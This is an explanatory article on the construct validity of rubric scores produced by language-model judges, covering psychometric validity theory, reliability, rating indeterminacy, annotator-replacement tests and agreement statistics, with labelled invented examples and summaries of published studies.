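# Construct validity of model-judged criteria and validation against held-out human rankings

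## Criteria, model verdicts and human rankings

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of a named property. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for tests of traits such as anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. People who evaluate language model output now face a similar problem, because an essay or a piece of advice has no answer key. Researchers write criteria for a good response, such as "states the main risk", prompt a language model to decide whether each response meets them, and combine the decisions into a score. They then check the score against people's rankings of the same responses.

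A good result in this comparison does not by itself show that the model correctly recognised which responses stated the main risk. Explaining why requires some definitions. A *criterion* is a written requirement for a response, and a *rubric* is a set of criteria, with or without weights. The *judge* is the language model that assesses the responses. Its *verdict* is its answer to whether, or how far, one response satisfies one criterion. A *human label* is a person's answer to the same question under a stated protocol. A *human ranking* is a person's overall ordering of the responses to one prompt from best to worst, which need not involve any criterion. The shortest ranking is a choice between two responses.

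### How the design works

Researchers start with a set of prompts and several responses to each. Let p stand for a prompt, x for a response and c for a criterion. The judge receives p, x and the wording of c, and returns a verdict m_c(p, x), in the simplest case 1 for yes and 0 for no. A person who answered the same question would supply a human label, h_c(p, x). The score is a weighted sum of the verdicts:

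S(p, x) = Σ_c w_c · m_c(p, x)

The weight w_c is the number that multiplies the verdict on criterion c.

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an open-source framework that sends the judge one criterion per call. This is meant to limit the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences the assessment of a specific criterion. For a yes-or-no criterion, the judge returns "met" or "unmet", or declines to decide if the response provides too little information. Criteria can have negative weights, so that a fault lowers the score.

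The weights can come from the people who wrote the rubric or from data. Rao and Callison-Burch tested their framework on ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions for AI research agents. Experienced AI researchers wrote its rubrics and weighted each criterion from 1 for a nice-to-have point to 3 for a core finding. For 1,240 student answers in college chemistry, Rao and Callison-Burch instead inferred the weights from teaching assistants' scores by least-squares regression.

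In the design at issue the data are human rankings. A common way to fit the weights is a logistic model of pairs. For two responses x and y to the same prompt, the model puts the probability that a person prefers x at

1 / (1 + exp(−[S(p, x) − S(p, y)]))

and the researchers choose the weights that make the observed preferences most probable. Only differences between responses to the same prompt enter the formula. If the judge returns the same verdict on a criterion for every response to a prompt, that criterion cancels, and the rankings of that prompt carry no information about its weight. The human labels h_c do not enter the formula at all.

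With the weights fixed, the researchers compute S for prompts they had set aside and compare it with the human rankings. They usually report pair accuracy, the share of response pairs in which the response the human preferred has the higher S. The set-aside rankings count as held-out only if nobody used them to write or select criteria, tune the judge or fit weights. Even reading through all the rankings for rubric ideas counts as using them.

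### An invented study

In a hypothetical example, researchers collect 300 prompts in which people ask for practical advice, with four responses to each. They write six criteria, and a judge returns a verdict on each criterion for each response, which makes 7,200 verdicts. Three people rank each set of four responses, which makes 900 rankings. The researchers fit the weights on the rankings for 200 prompts and hold out the other 100. Each ranking contains six pairs, so the held-out rankings yield 1,800 individual preferences, but these cover only 600 distinct pairs from 100 prompts.

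Nobody collects human labels on the criteria. That is a believable economy, since three people labelling everything would have to give 21,600 answers.

In one prompt, a person asks whether to pay a deposit on a flat they haven't seen. The table gives the judge's verdicts on the four responses, each response's score under a set of fitted weights, and the rank each human ranker gave it.

| Invented data | Weight | A | B | C | D |
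|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the main risk | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Names a concrete next step | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Answers the question asked | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Makes no unsupported claim | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Says when to get expert help | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains technical terms | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Score S** | | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Place given by person 1 | | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
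| Place given by person 2 | | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Place given by person 3 | | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The score ranks the responses A, B, C, D. Person 1 agrees on all six pairs, person 2 disagrees only about B and C, and person 3 disagrees only about A and B, so the score matches 16 of 18 preferences. Under the logistic model, the probability that a person prefers A to B is about 57%, and the probability that they prefer A to D is about 90%. "Answers the question asked" has the largest weight but doesn't affect the ranking on this prompt, because all four responses received a 1 on it.

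Suppose response C contains the sentence "listings are not always what they seem". The judge returned 0 for whether the response states the main risk, which is losing the deposit to a fraud. Some readers would probably say that this sentence does state it, but the table can't show whether they would.

### Constructs and construct validity

The term comes from Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They define a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". In the invented study, the attribute belongs to a text instead of a person. The construct is whether the response states the main risk, and the study records a row of ones and zeros. On their account, constructs range from near-pure description to highly theoretical entities, and criteria vary in the same way. "Contains a phone number" requires hardly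 any theory, "states the main risk" requires some view of which risk is the main one, and "is tactful" requires much more theory.

An example from Cronbach and Meehl applies almost unchanged to model-judged criteria. Suppose a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. If the claim is only that the test predicts sweating, the coefficient and the study conditions are all that need reporting, and it makes no sense to ask for another interpretation because nobody has offered one. Once somebody claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, rival interpretations become relevant. The test may instead measure academic ambition, in which case a threat to the students' money should produce a different result. Support for the anxiety claim then also depends on ratings by acquaintances, differences between diagnosed groups, and the absence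 of a correlation with social class or career aims. A construct gets its meaning from a web of such expected relations, which Cronbach and Meehl call a nomological network, and investigators support a claim to have measured it by testing predictions from different parts of that network.

They also argue that validity is a matter of degree and applies to particular inferences. People may draw several inferences from one test, some sound and others not. A rubric with six criteria therefore needs a separate validity argument for each criterion, or a theory strong enough to connect them.

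Forty years later, Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* brought the separate kinds of validity together under construct validity, and located it in the meaning of the scores rather than in the test. Messick describes two ways to distort that meaning. In construct underrepresentation, the assessment is too narrow, as when a judge recognises a risk only if the response uses the word "risk". In construct-irrelevant variance, something extraneous affects the score, as when a confident tone earns a 1. He also distinguishes measurement from prediction, which matters a great deal for rubrics. If a test of subject knowledge demands heavy reading, the reading contaminates it as a measure of knowledge. But if the only aim is to predict a later performance that also requires reading, the contamination counts as relevant, so a flaw in the measurement can improve the prediction.

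Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, argues that how much evidence is enough depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. He separates the interpretive argument, the chain of inferences from a score to a conclusion, from the validity argument, the case for believing that chain. For the invented study, a full chain might run: the judge returned 1, so the response states the main risk in the intended sense; responses that do so tend to rank higher; therefore people value hearing about the risk. Researchers should gather evidence for the weakest inference in the chain. Rankings are often convenient to gather, and Kane worried that researchers who don't lay out the inferences will collect whatever evidence is convenient and treat it as a complete answer.

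Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject this approach. For them, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes, whatever evidence anyone has gathered. Suppose long responses usually state the main risk, and the judge reacts only to length. Its verdicts will then correlate with whether a response states the main risk, but they won't measure it. A thorough study of the older kind should catch this too, since Cronbach and Meehl include experimental intervention among their methods, but it is easier to forget to check when the theory is about patterns of correlation. The causal account is harder to apply to a criterion such as "is tactful", because there may be no such attribute apart from readers' reactions. For plain criteria, the causal question seems closer to what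 a researcher wants to know. The definition in terms of evidence and theory better describes what a researcher can report, and "construct validity" keeps that meaning below.

### Reliability

Reliability is how consistent scores are across runs, wordings or raters. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) explain that random error reduces reliability, while systematic error reduces validity. A judge that rejects response C on every run and under every wording of the instruction is reliable on that point but may still be wrong.

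A reliability coefficient computed from a judge's verdicts can depend heavily on how much the answers differ. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) treats the response as the examinee, the rubric as the test and the judge as the scorer. Zhu built short answers to science questions from known parts, so the correct verdict on each of ten checklist lines per answer was known without human raters. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged 210 answers, 180 of which produced usable output. A standard coefficient of internal consistency, which rises as the checklist lines correlate more strongly across answers, was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, although 4.72% of the judge's individual verdicts were wrong. Zhu acknowledges that the near match is partly luck, because the judge's errors happened to cluster in a way that kept the coefficient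 high. The simulation is stronger evidence, because changing only how much the answers differed from one another, at the same error rate, moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. With one judge and one prompt, there is no variation between scorers, so a statement about the judge itself requires correct labels or varied instructions.

### "Criterion" in psychometrics

In psychometrics, a criterion is an outcome outside the test that an investigator checks the test's scores against. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer does not care whether an applicant can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about, which is the criterion. The investigator gives the test, obtains an independent measure of the criterion and computes the correlation between the two.

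This usage is confusing when applied to rubrics, because the "criterion" in the psychometric sense is the human rankings, while the rubric's own criteria are closer to test items. A paper that reports "criterion validity" for a rubric has shown that the rubric's score agrees with some outside measure, but not that any individual criterion, such as "states the main risk", is valid. Calling the outside measure an *external standard* avoids this confusion.

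An external standard can also be a poor one. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist who rates an easy-going patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. They see no reason to think this is a better sign of rigidity than the test that the rating is meant to check. Researchers have mostly validated language-model judges by correlating their verdicts with human judgements, and Chehbouni and colleagues similarly object that the human judgements may not be valid.

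### Three questions

A single pair accuracy makes it easy to run together three questions that need separate answers:

- Did the judge apply the criterion as people would?
- Does the score predict how people rank responses?
- Do people value what the criterion describes?

The invented study can use its 100 held-out prompts to test whether the score predicts human rankings. The researchers did not collect h_c, so they cannot compare it with m_c to check whether the judge applies a criterion as people do. The weight of 1.0 on "states the main risk" multiplies the judge's verdicts, so it measures how much people value a statement of the risk only to the extent that those verdicts are right.

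If the weights stay fixed, a wrong verdict can predict the human rankings better than a correct one. Suppose all three people would have said that Response C does state the main risk. Correcting the model's verdict raises the response's score from 2.9 to 3.9 and puts it first, but the score then matches 12 of the 18 preferences instead of 16. Refitting the weights on corrected verdicts might recover some of the lost agreement.

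## Why a model's verdict is not a human label

Verdicts are cheaper than human labels and come in the same format, so it is tempting to treat the two as interchangeable. The argument against doing so without evidence has three premises:

1. A human label records how a person from some population applied the criterion under some protocol.
2. A verdict records how one model responded to the criterion's text.
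3. Whether the two coincide is an empirical matter, and the answer varies with the criterion, the responses and the judge.

If these are right, a researcher who wants to use verdicts as human labels needs evidence from the setting at hand.

The shorthand h_c(p, x) omits the person r who gives the label and the protocol π they follow, meaning the instructions, the training, any worked examples and the available answers. Changing either could change the label, so in full it is h_c(p, x; r, π). A model's verdict depends on the model M, the instructions q around the criterion and the run t, so in full it is m_c(p, x; M, q, t). The label and the verdict share only the prompt p, the response x and the criterion c.

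The argument is about where an answer came from, not whether verdicts are worse than labels. It also applies between groups of people. Physicians' labels for "explains technical terms" are not patients' labels, although both are human. The argument depends most on the third premise. Measured agreement between judges and people varies too much across criteria to justify skipping the check on a new one, and the reasons for the gaps differ with the kind of criterion.

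### When a fact is the standard

If a person and a model judge both mark a 212-word response as meeting the criterion "is under 200 words", they agree but are both wrong. Researchers have to choose a counting rule, such as whether headings count, but after that a few lines of code can check the criterion, so there is no reason to consult a person or a judge.

People make mistakes too, so a study has to name the target a model's verdict should match, which may not be a human label. For "is under 200 words", the target is the word count. For "a patient would understand this", the target is how patients understand the text, and the direct way to find out is to ask them. "Contains no factual error" is harder because the target is the facts, and checking them takes work.

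In an example from *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), three crowd workers rated the factual accuracy of a ChatGPT answer which claimed that an SD card needs no power supply. Two of them rated it entirely accurate, and that became the human label. In September 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash all rated it "partially accurate" and pointed to the false claim. The judges were right and the label was wrong if the target is accuracy, but the judges were wrong if the target is what such crowd workers would say.

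Whether a response "states the main risk" depends partly on facts and partly on how readers understand it. Fraud is the main risk of paying a landlord the renter hasn't met, which is a fact about renting. But whether "listings are not always what they seem" states that risk depends on what readers take from it. A usable target might be whether someone about to pay the deposit would learn from the response that they could lose it to a fraudster. The labels should then come from people like that renter, and a fraud investigator's label could be the wrong one to collect.

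### When several answers are defensible

A criterion such as "is appropriately cautious" may have no single right answer. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes two reasons for this. An instruction is ambiguous if it gives too little context to infer what its author meant, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept. "Appropriately cautious" is both ambiguous and vague. It doesn't specify whether the reader is a first-time renter or a lawyer, and even if it did, people could reasonably disagree about how much warning is appropriate.

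*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a person or a model could find more than one rating of the same item reasonable. Most studies nevertheless use forced choice, in which each rater must pick one answer. When a rater finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable, people and models may differ in how they choose between them.

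An invented example shows how this affects the choice of a judge. People assess whether each of 100 responses is appropriately cautious. They find only one answer defensible for 50 responses and both "yes" and "no" defensible for the other 50. When forced to choose one answer for each of the second 50, they say "yes".

| Invented data | Responses | People's forced choice | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
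| Only "yes" is defensible | 30 | yes | yes | yes |
| Only "no" is defensible | 20 | no | no | yes on 10, no on 10 |
| Both are defensible | 50 | yes | no | yes |
| **Agreement with the forced choices** | | | 50% | 90% |
| **Indefensible verdicts** | | | 0 | 10 |

Judge A never returns a verdict that people would reject on reflection, while judge B returns ten such verdicts. A researcher who compares the judges' verdicts with people's forced choices will still pick judge B, because it breaks ties the way people do.

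Collecting more forced choices does not fix this. Suppose that, for one response, a share θ_Y of people would accept only "yes", a share θ_B would accept either answer, and a person in the second group picks "yes" with probability f. The share who choose "yes" is then

O_Y = θ_Y + f · θ_B

If 70% of raters choose "yes", it could mean that 70% accept only "yes" and nobody accepts both answers. It could also mean that 30% accept only "yes" and 50% accept both, with four in five of that 50% choosing "yes". In an earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan and colleagues prove the general result that, even if raters never make mistakes, forced choices cannot reveal which answers they find reasonable unless the options cover every combination of reasonable answers. They propose letting raters mark all the answers they find reasonable,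 which they call a response set.

In the published version, Guerdan and colleagues compared the two approaches on 11 real rating tasks with 9 commercial language models. Judges selected by validation against forced choices performed as much as 31% worse than judges selected with response sets. This was the largest gap they found, so the usual gap may be much smaller.

Checking a judge against response sets can expose a bad verdict only where people rule an answer out. A judge that answers "yes" to everything in the table would give an indefensible verdict on only 20 of the 100 responses. Researchers could instead narrow the criterion, for instance to "tells the reader to check who owns the flat before paying". People would probably agree more about that, but it covers only part of caution, a problem Messick called construct underrepresentation.

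### When the labels follow conventions the text omits

People often apply a criterion using something they learned in training or from the material, whereas a model judge is given only the criterion's wording. The clearest recent examples come from a study by Rao and Callison-Burch, who compared judges with human labels on nine sets of texts from seven public benchmarks, for a total of 5,003 judgments, each of one text on one criterion. The main runs took place on 19 September 2026. Besides Luna, Gemini and DeepSeek, they tested Jev, a classifier from the company TypeSafe that returns probabilities over the permitted answers and writes no text. The researchers fixed the criterion wording in advance and gave every judge the same wording, without examples or tuning.

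One set came from ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12. Two trained raters had scored each essay's grammar from 1 to 5, and the human label was the mean of their scores, rounded to a whole level. The level descriptions differ mainly in the word they use for the amount of error, which is "throughout" at level 1, "many" at level 2, "some" at level 3 and "minimal" at level 4. The four judges matched the label exactly on 0.4% to 19.0% of essays, while the two raters matched each other on 50.4%. On average, the judges scored the essays 0.99 to 1.95 levels below the label.

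Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters counted errors against what is normal for learners. The raters worked from the same level descriptions as the judges, so any such norm must have come from their training. Both raters put one essay's grammar at level 2, while every judge put it at level 1. Gemini's explanation was that nearly every clause contained an error, which fits the level 1 wording, "throughout". The descriptions don't specify how many errors separate level 2's "many" from "throughout", and someone who has read hundreds of learner essays will judge that differently from someone who hasn't.

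The judges could still tell stronger essays from weaker ones. Averaged over the six traits that the raters scored, Jev's levels had a rank correlation of 0.481 with the mean of the two raters, compared with 0.483 between the raters themselves. This comparison slightly favors Jev, because a mean of two ratings is less noisy than a single rating. Adding one level to all of Gemini's verdicts raised its exact matches across the six traits from 29.8% to 59.6%, above the 51.4% between the two raters. Rao and Callison-Burch chose that correction after seeing the labels, so the improvement shows where the error lies but doesn't estimate how well a corrected judge would do on new essays.

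In a second example, the criterion's wording stays the same but the texts change. Dialogue researchers had rated how engaging chatbot replies from two collections, PersonaChat and Topical-Chat, were on a three-level scale. The four judges scored the PersonaChat replies 0.73 to 1.03 levels below the human labels, but the Topical-Chat replies only 0.01 to 0.31 levels below. The human raters had given the top level in 59.4% of their PersonaChat ratings and 34.7% of their Topical-Chat ratings. Rao and Callison-Burch interpret this as a sign that raters judged each reply against the others in its collection. If they are right, the labels can't be used to tell which collection is more engaging, and a judge that applies one fixed standard might compare the collections better.

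A few labels contradict the text. One yes-or-no criterion for Topical-Chat was whether a reply makes good use of the fact supplied with the conversation. Three of the sampled conversations had no fact, only a marker in its place, yet the raters marked all 18 replies in them as meeting the criterion. Each of the three language models marked 12 or 13 of the 18 as failing it. Presumably the raters had decided to pass replies when there was no fact to use, which is reasonable but can't be inferred from the criterion's wording.

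Rao and Callison-Burch call their account exploratory, and it has gaps. They inferred the conventions from the judges' errors but did not test them, for example by giving the judges sample essays for each level. The sentence they wrote to introduce the grammar scale described level 5 as "native-like facility", which may have pushed the judges towards a harsher standard. Language models may also tend to avoid top marks in general. Another classifier, Perplexity's Decider, received the same text and no sample essays, yet it matched the ELLIPSE labels exactly in 51.0% of judgments across the six traits, almost the same rate as the human raters. Nothing Perplexity has disclosed about Decider's training explains this.

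The argument from provenance still holds despite the Decider result, because it doesn't depend on why verdicts and labels diverge. The Decider result is good evidence for the third premise, since it shows that the gap on one set of essays changes with the judge. The engagement ratings show that the gap also changes with the responses. It changes with the criterion too. On cohesion, where the ELLIPSE levels refer to things a reader can point to, such as transitional words, the original four judges matched the label on 35.8% to 44.6% of the same essays, while the two raters matched each other on 45.3%.

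### When the judge answers a different question

A judge can also apply its instructions correctly and still judge the wrong property. In June 2026 Carson Rodrigues posted a preprint about teams of AI agents, reporting that the hallucination rate rose from 0.492 to 0.658 when every agent could see its teammates' full output. He took this to mean that errors spread through the team. He withdraws the claim in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026). He had not saved the outputs behind the preprint, so he re-examined a later, unpublished version of the experiment from July 2026.

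In that version, three agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 planned a trip, and the booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination. The judge, gpt-4o-mini, received six true facts about the trip and one agent's output, and flagged every fact the output contradicted. A trial's score was the share of facts flagged, averaged over eight outputs. The mean score was 0.289 in 25 trials without communication and 0.554 in 10 trials with full broadcasting, a difference of 0.265 (95% confidence interval 0.225 to 0.305).

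The trouble is that agents who read each other's messages discuss them. A planner may write that the booking record has Lisbon although the task has Barcelona. That output contains a statement incompatible with the true destination, so the judge flags it, but the planner has caught the error and not made it. Let H_A be the rate at which outputs assert a wrong value as their own and H_T the rate at which they only report one as somebody else's claim. The judge's instructions lead it to count both:

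H_M = H_A + H_T

The difference between the two conditions is therefore ΔH_M = ΔH_A + ΔH_T, and the claim about errors spreading concerned only ΔH_A.

On 12 October 2026, Rodrigues used three judges from different companies, gpt-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, to classify whether each output asserted a wrong value for a fact, attributed a wrong value to another source, gave the correct value or did not address the fact. Under the majority verdict, broadcasting raised the rate at which outputs mentioned a wrong value by 0.1996, close to the original effect. The rate of attributed wrong values rose by 0.2204, while the rate of asserted wrong values changed by −0.0208 (95% interval −0.0458 to 0.0041). Of the 50 outputs in which a planner or advisor had been exposed to the wrong destination, 49 attributed it to another source and none asserted it.

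Broadcasting gives agents their teammates' claims to report, so the treatment widened the gap between the question the judge answered and the property it was meant to measure. If the judge had counted the same number of reported errors in both conditions, H_T would have cancelled and the comparison would have been sound. More trials would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong quantity. A better model would not have helped either, since the newer judges reproduced most of the effect when Rodrigues counted mentions.

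The corrected result is less certain than the diagnosis. No human has yet labeled outputs for the distinction between asserting and attributing, although Rodrigues has drawn 120 outputs for this purpose. In further runs in November 2026, with 40 trials per condition and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judges, broadcasting lowered the rate of asserted errors by 0.0505 when both judges had to find an error, but raised it by 0.0161 when one was enough. Mentions rose under both rules.

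Rubrics for advice are open to the same mistake. A judge told to check for a mention of fraud will return 1 for "some people worry about scams, but this is a nice area", which mentions the risk only to dismiss it. If researchers compare a blunt assistant with a reassuring one, the reassuring one will produce more of these sentences.

### When a judge agrees with people as well as they agree with each other

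If a judge agrees with human annotators as closely as they agree with one another, it seems fussy to keep insisting on the difference. Calderon and colleagues turned this thought into a statistical procedure in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). For a yes-or-no criterion it works like this:

1. At least three people label the same sample of responses, and the judge returns a verdict on each.
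2. The researchers set one person aside. For each response, they check how well that person's label matches the labels of the remaining people, and how well the judge's verdict matches them.
3. They compute ρ_J, the share of responses on which the judge does at least as well as the person, and ρ_H, the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
4. They test whether ρ_J exceeds ρ_H − ε. The allowance ε, fixed in advance, reflects the time and money that a model saves.
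5. They repeat this for every person and correct for the number of tests. The judge passes if it meets the standard against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models and four ways of prompting, and found that models can sometimes replace human annotators. The test is more demanding than an agreement rate alone, and passing it supports using the tested judge, with the same instructions, in place of one more annotator from the same group, on similar responses and at the chosen ε.

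The original procedure requires the same people to label every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a panel of human labels for each item, replaces one label with the model's verdict, and tests whether agreement is at most slightly worse than with human labels alone. On real data, models passed in about half of the setups. The outcome depended mainly on the task, so a pass on one task is weak evidence about another.

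The test also counts errors without regard to where they fall. In an invented example, three people and a judge decide whether each of 100 responses states the main risk. Nine responses state it indirectly. All three people accept these nine, while the judge rejects them but makes no other mistakes. Each person mislabels nine of the other responses, and no two people mislabel the same one. To compare the judge with person 1, the test scores both against the other two people. The judge does worse than person 1 on the nine indirect responses and better on the nine that person 1 mislabeled. They tie on the rest, including the responses that person 2 or person 3 mislabeled, because those two people then disagree and any answer matches one of them. So ρ_J and ρ_H are both 0.91. With ε = 0.1, the judge passes against person 1 (one-sided p of about 0.01) and, by symmetry, against the other two.

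This judge fairly passes the test, even though it misses every indirect statement of the risk. Anyone who used its verdicts to compare a blunt assistant with a tactful one would conclude that the blunt one states more risks. People's random errors would affect both assistants about equally. Passing also doesn't show that the panel applied the criterion as its authors intended, because the test uses the panel's labels as the standard. If three annotators share a convention that the criterion's text omits, a judge does well on the test by following that convention too.

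### When one judge runs many times

Language models are cheap to rerun, and their answers vary. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found that model judges' scores have low reliability across runs and are almost arbitrary in the worst case. Ten runs of one model are not necessarily equivalent to ten raters, whose individual errors average out.

Only t changes between runs in m_c(p, x; M, q, t). The model, its training, the instructions and the wording stay the same, and so does any error that comes from them. If the judge has a 70% chance of wrongly rejecting an indirect statement of the risk, about 70% of its verdicts on that response will be wrong over many runs. Taking the majority verdict makes this worse. A single verdict is right 30% of the time, while the majority of eleven independent runs is right about 8% of the time. Repetition is worth doing because it removes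 the error that varies between runs, but it doesn't provide an independent interpretation of the criterion.

Using several models as judges is of limited help because they can make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch compared Jev's 84 most confident wrong answers on graded criteria with the verdicts of Luna, Gemini and DeepSeek on the same items. Of these 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 50%, based on how often each model made that mistake elsewhere on the same criterion. Panels of judges were not significantly more accurate than the best single judge. Some of the shared "errors" may be disputable labels, since the human raters had disagreed on many of these items. Other possible causes are overlapping training data, literal reading of the criterion and a common reluctance to give top marks, and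 the data cannot separate them.

Human raters share errors too. The ELLIPSE raters were trained to score alike, so their scores are not fully independent either. But a researcher can test how much the labels depend on that training by recruiting outside raters with different training or none. Rerunning the same model judge with the same instructions does not provide a similar test.

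## How closely model verdicts match human labels

When people and a model judge have assessed the same responses, researchers can compare their verdicts one by one. How closely the verdicts seem to match depends heavily on the statistic, so it helps to work through the usual ones using a single table.

### Measures of agreement

In this invented example, people and a judge each decide whether 1,000 items are met. An item is one response paired with one criterion.

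| Invented data | People: met | People: unmet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: met | 280 | 15 | 295 |
| Judge: unmet | 420 | 285 | 705 |
| **Total** | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of the items people marked as met that the judge also marked as met. Here it is 280 of 700, or 0.40. Specificity is the corresponding share for unmet items, here 285 of 300, or 0.95. The judge is strict, since it rarely accepts items people reject but misses most of the items they accept. Overall, it marked 29.5% of items as met, while people marked 70%.

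Raw agreement is the share of items on which the two answers match, (280 + 285) / 1,000, or 56.5%. Some of those matches would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement the judge and the people would reach if they answered independently but kept their overall rates of "met". In the table, p_e = 0.70 × 0.295 + 0.30 × 0.705 = 0.418, which makes κ about 0.25. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

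Many papers on rubrics report macro F1 instead. For "met", precision is the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that people agree with (280 of 295), recall is the sensitivity, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 0.563. The same calculation for "unmet" gives 0.567, and macro F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, 0.565. Coin-flip verdicts would score about 0.5, so a macro F1 of 0.75 is only about halfway between guessing and perfect agreement.

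Raw agreement can be high even when the judge doesn't distinguish met items from unmet ones. If people mark 90% of items as met and the judge answers "met" every time, raw agreement is 90%, but kappa is 0, specificity is 0 and macro F1 is about 0.47.

Kappa and macro F1 detect this case, but they also change with the share of items that people mark as met. Suppose the strict judge keeps the same sensitivity and specificity but assesses weaker responses, where people mark only 30% of items as met. Raw agreement rises from 56.5% to 78.5%, kappa from 0.25 to 0.41 and macro F1 from 0.565 to 0.69, although the judge is no better. Two studies with different kappas may therefore have tested equally good judges on different responses.

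None of these three statistics shows the direction of the errors. If the judge's labels and the human labels were swapped, the judge would be lenient, marking 70% of items as met where people mark 29.5%. All three statistics would stay the same, but sensitivity and specificity would change. If a paper reports the four counts in the table, readers can compute all of these measures and use sensitivity and specificity to correct a biased figure such as the 29.5%.

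### Comparisons on real criteria

Four studies compared model verdicts with human labels on different kinds of material. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, had a judge check individual steps in solutions to maths problems. Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *ProfBench*, had professionals in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting label long reports in their own fields. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, used reports on questions from nine broad areas, including history, business planning and consumer research. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, ran five recent judges on a sample of labeled items from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with physician-written criteria.

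| Study | Judge | Human labels | Items | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, November 2026 | GPT-OSS-20B | Two of the paper's authors | 664, from 100 maths solutions | Agreement 89.3%, kappa 0.76 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of over 40 set-ups | Professionals, on tasks they had written themselves | About half of a set of 7,347 | Macro F1 0.792 |
| Sharma and colleagues, November 2025 | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, separately | Nine annotators | 303 reports, with 20 to 43 criteria each | Macro F1 0.72 to 0.76 with two levels, 0.53 to 0.57 with three |
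| Han and Kim, October 2026 | Majority of Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Majority of physicians, without ties | 654 HealthBench items | Macro F1 0.681 |

The results are on different scales. In the maths study, agreement was 89.3% and kappa was 0.76. This corresponds to a macro F1 of about 0.88, the highest of the four, if the judge and the authors marked about the same share of items as met.

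Sharma and colleagues cite a macro F1 of 0.709 for HealthBench's own evaluation but don't name the judge. It was probably GPT-4.1, which Wang and colleagues adopted for their early experiments because HealthBench had used it. The rerun's lower score of 0.681 gives no sign that better models have closed the gap. It also doesn't show that newer judges are worse, because the rerun used a sample of the items and three of its five judges are small models.

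### Why the results range so widely

The maths criteria specify particular lines of algebra, such as "Expands the product correctly to xy + 2 + 1/(xy)", which anyone who can do the algebra can check. ResearchRubrics also includes criteria on whether a report connects its sources or merely lists them, and a reader has to judge how much connection is enough. This difference probably affects how closely model verdicts match human labels.

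Claude Haiku 4.5 also made few errors on concrete criteria in the science answers that Zhu constructed, accepting 10.4% of the claims that were absent and rejecting 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a judge can have a good average across a whole rubric and still be hardly usable on a few criteria.

Concreteness can't be the whole explanation, though. In ProfBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a macro F1 of 0.873 on physics tasks but only 0.702 on chemistry tasks. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting reached 0.902 on physics and 0.682 on chemistry, yet chemistry criteria aren't obviously vaguer than physics criteria. Scores differed much less between types of criterion. Gemini reached 0.813 on criteria about extracting information, 0.774 on reasoning and 0.768 on style. Macro F1 depends on the share of criteria that the reports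 met, so part of the gap between fields may reflect differences in that share.

Breaking a rubric into small, checkable items doesn't guarantee a better overall grade. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared ways of grading open-ended answers on four expert-graded benchmarks, with five language models. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria consistently did worse than simpler approaches, and giving the judge a single rubric did best. They measured the distance between the final grade and the experts' grade, so the verdicts on the separate criteria may have been right and the way they were combined wrong.

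Two of the paper's authors labeled the maths items. They had helped design the types of criterion and the judge's instructions, so they probably read the criteria much as those instructions intended. Xie and colleagues don't report how often the two agreed with each other. Their 89.3% figure should also be compared with a suitable baseline. The judge marked 74.2% of the recommended steps as met in solutions with a correct final answer and 24.7% in solutions with a wrong one. A rule that marked every recommended step as met when the final answer was correct, and as unmet when it was wrong, would match about three quarters of the judge's verdicts on those items.

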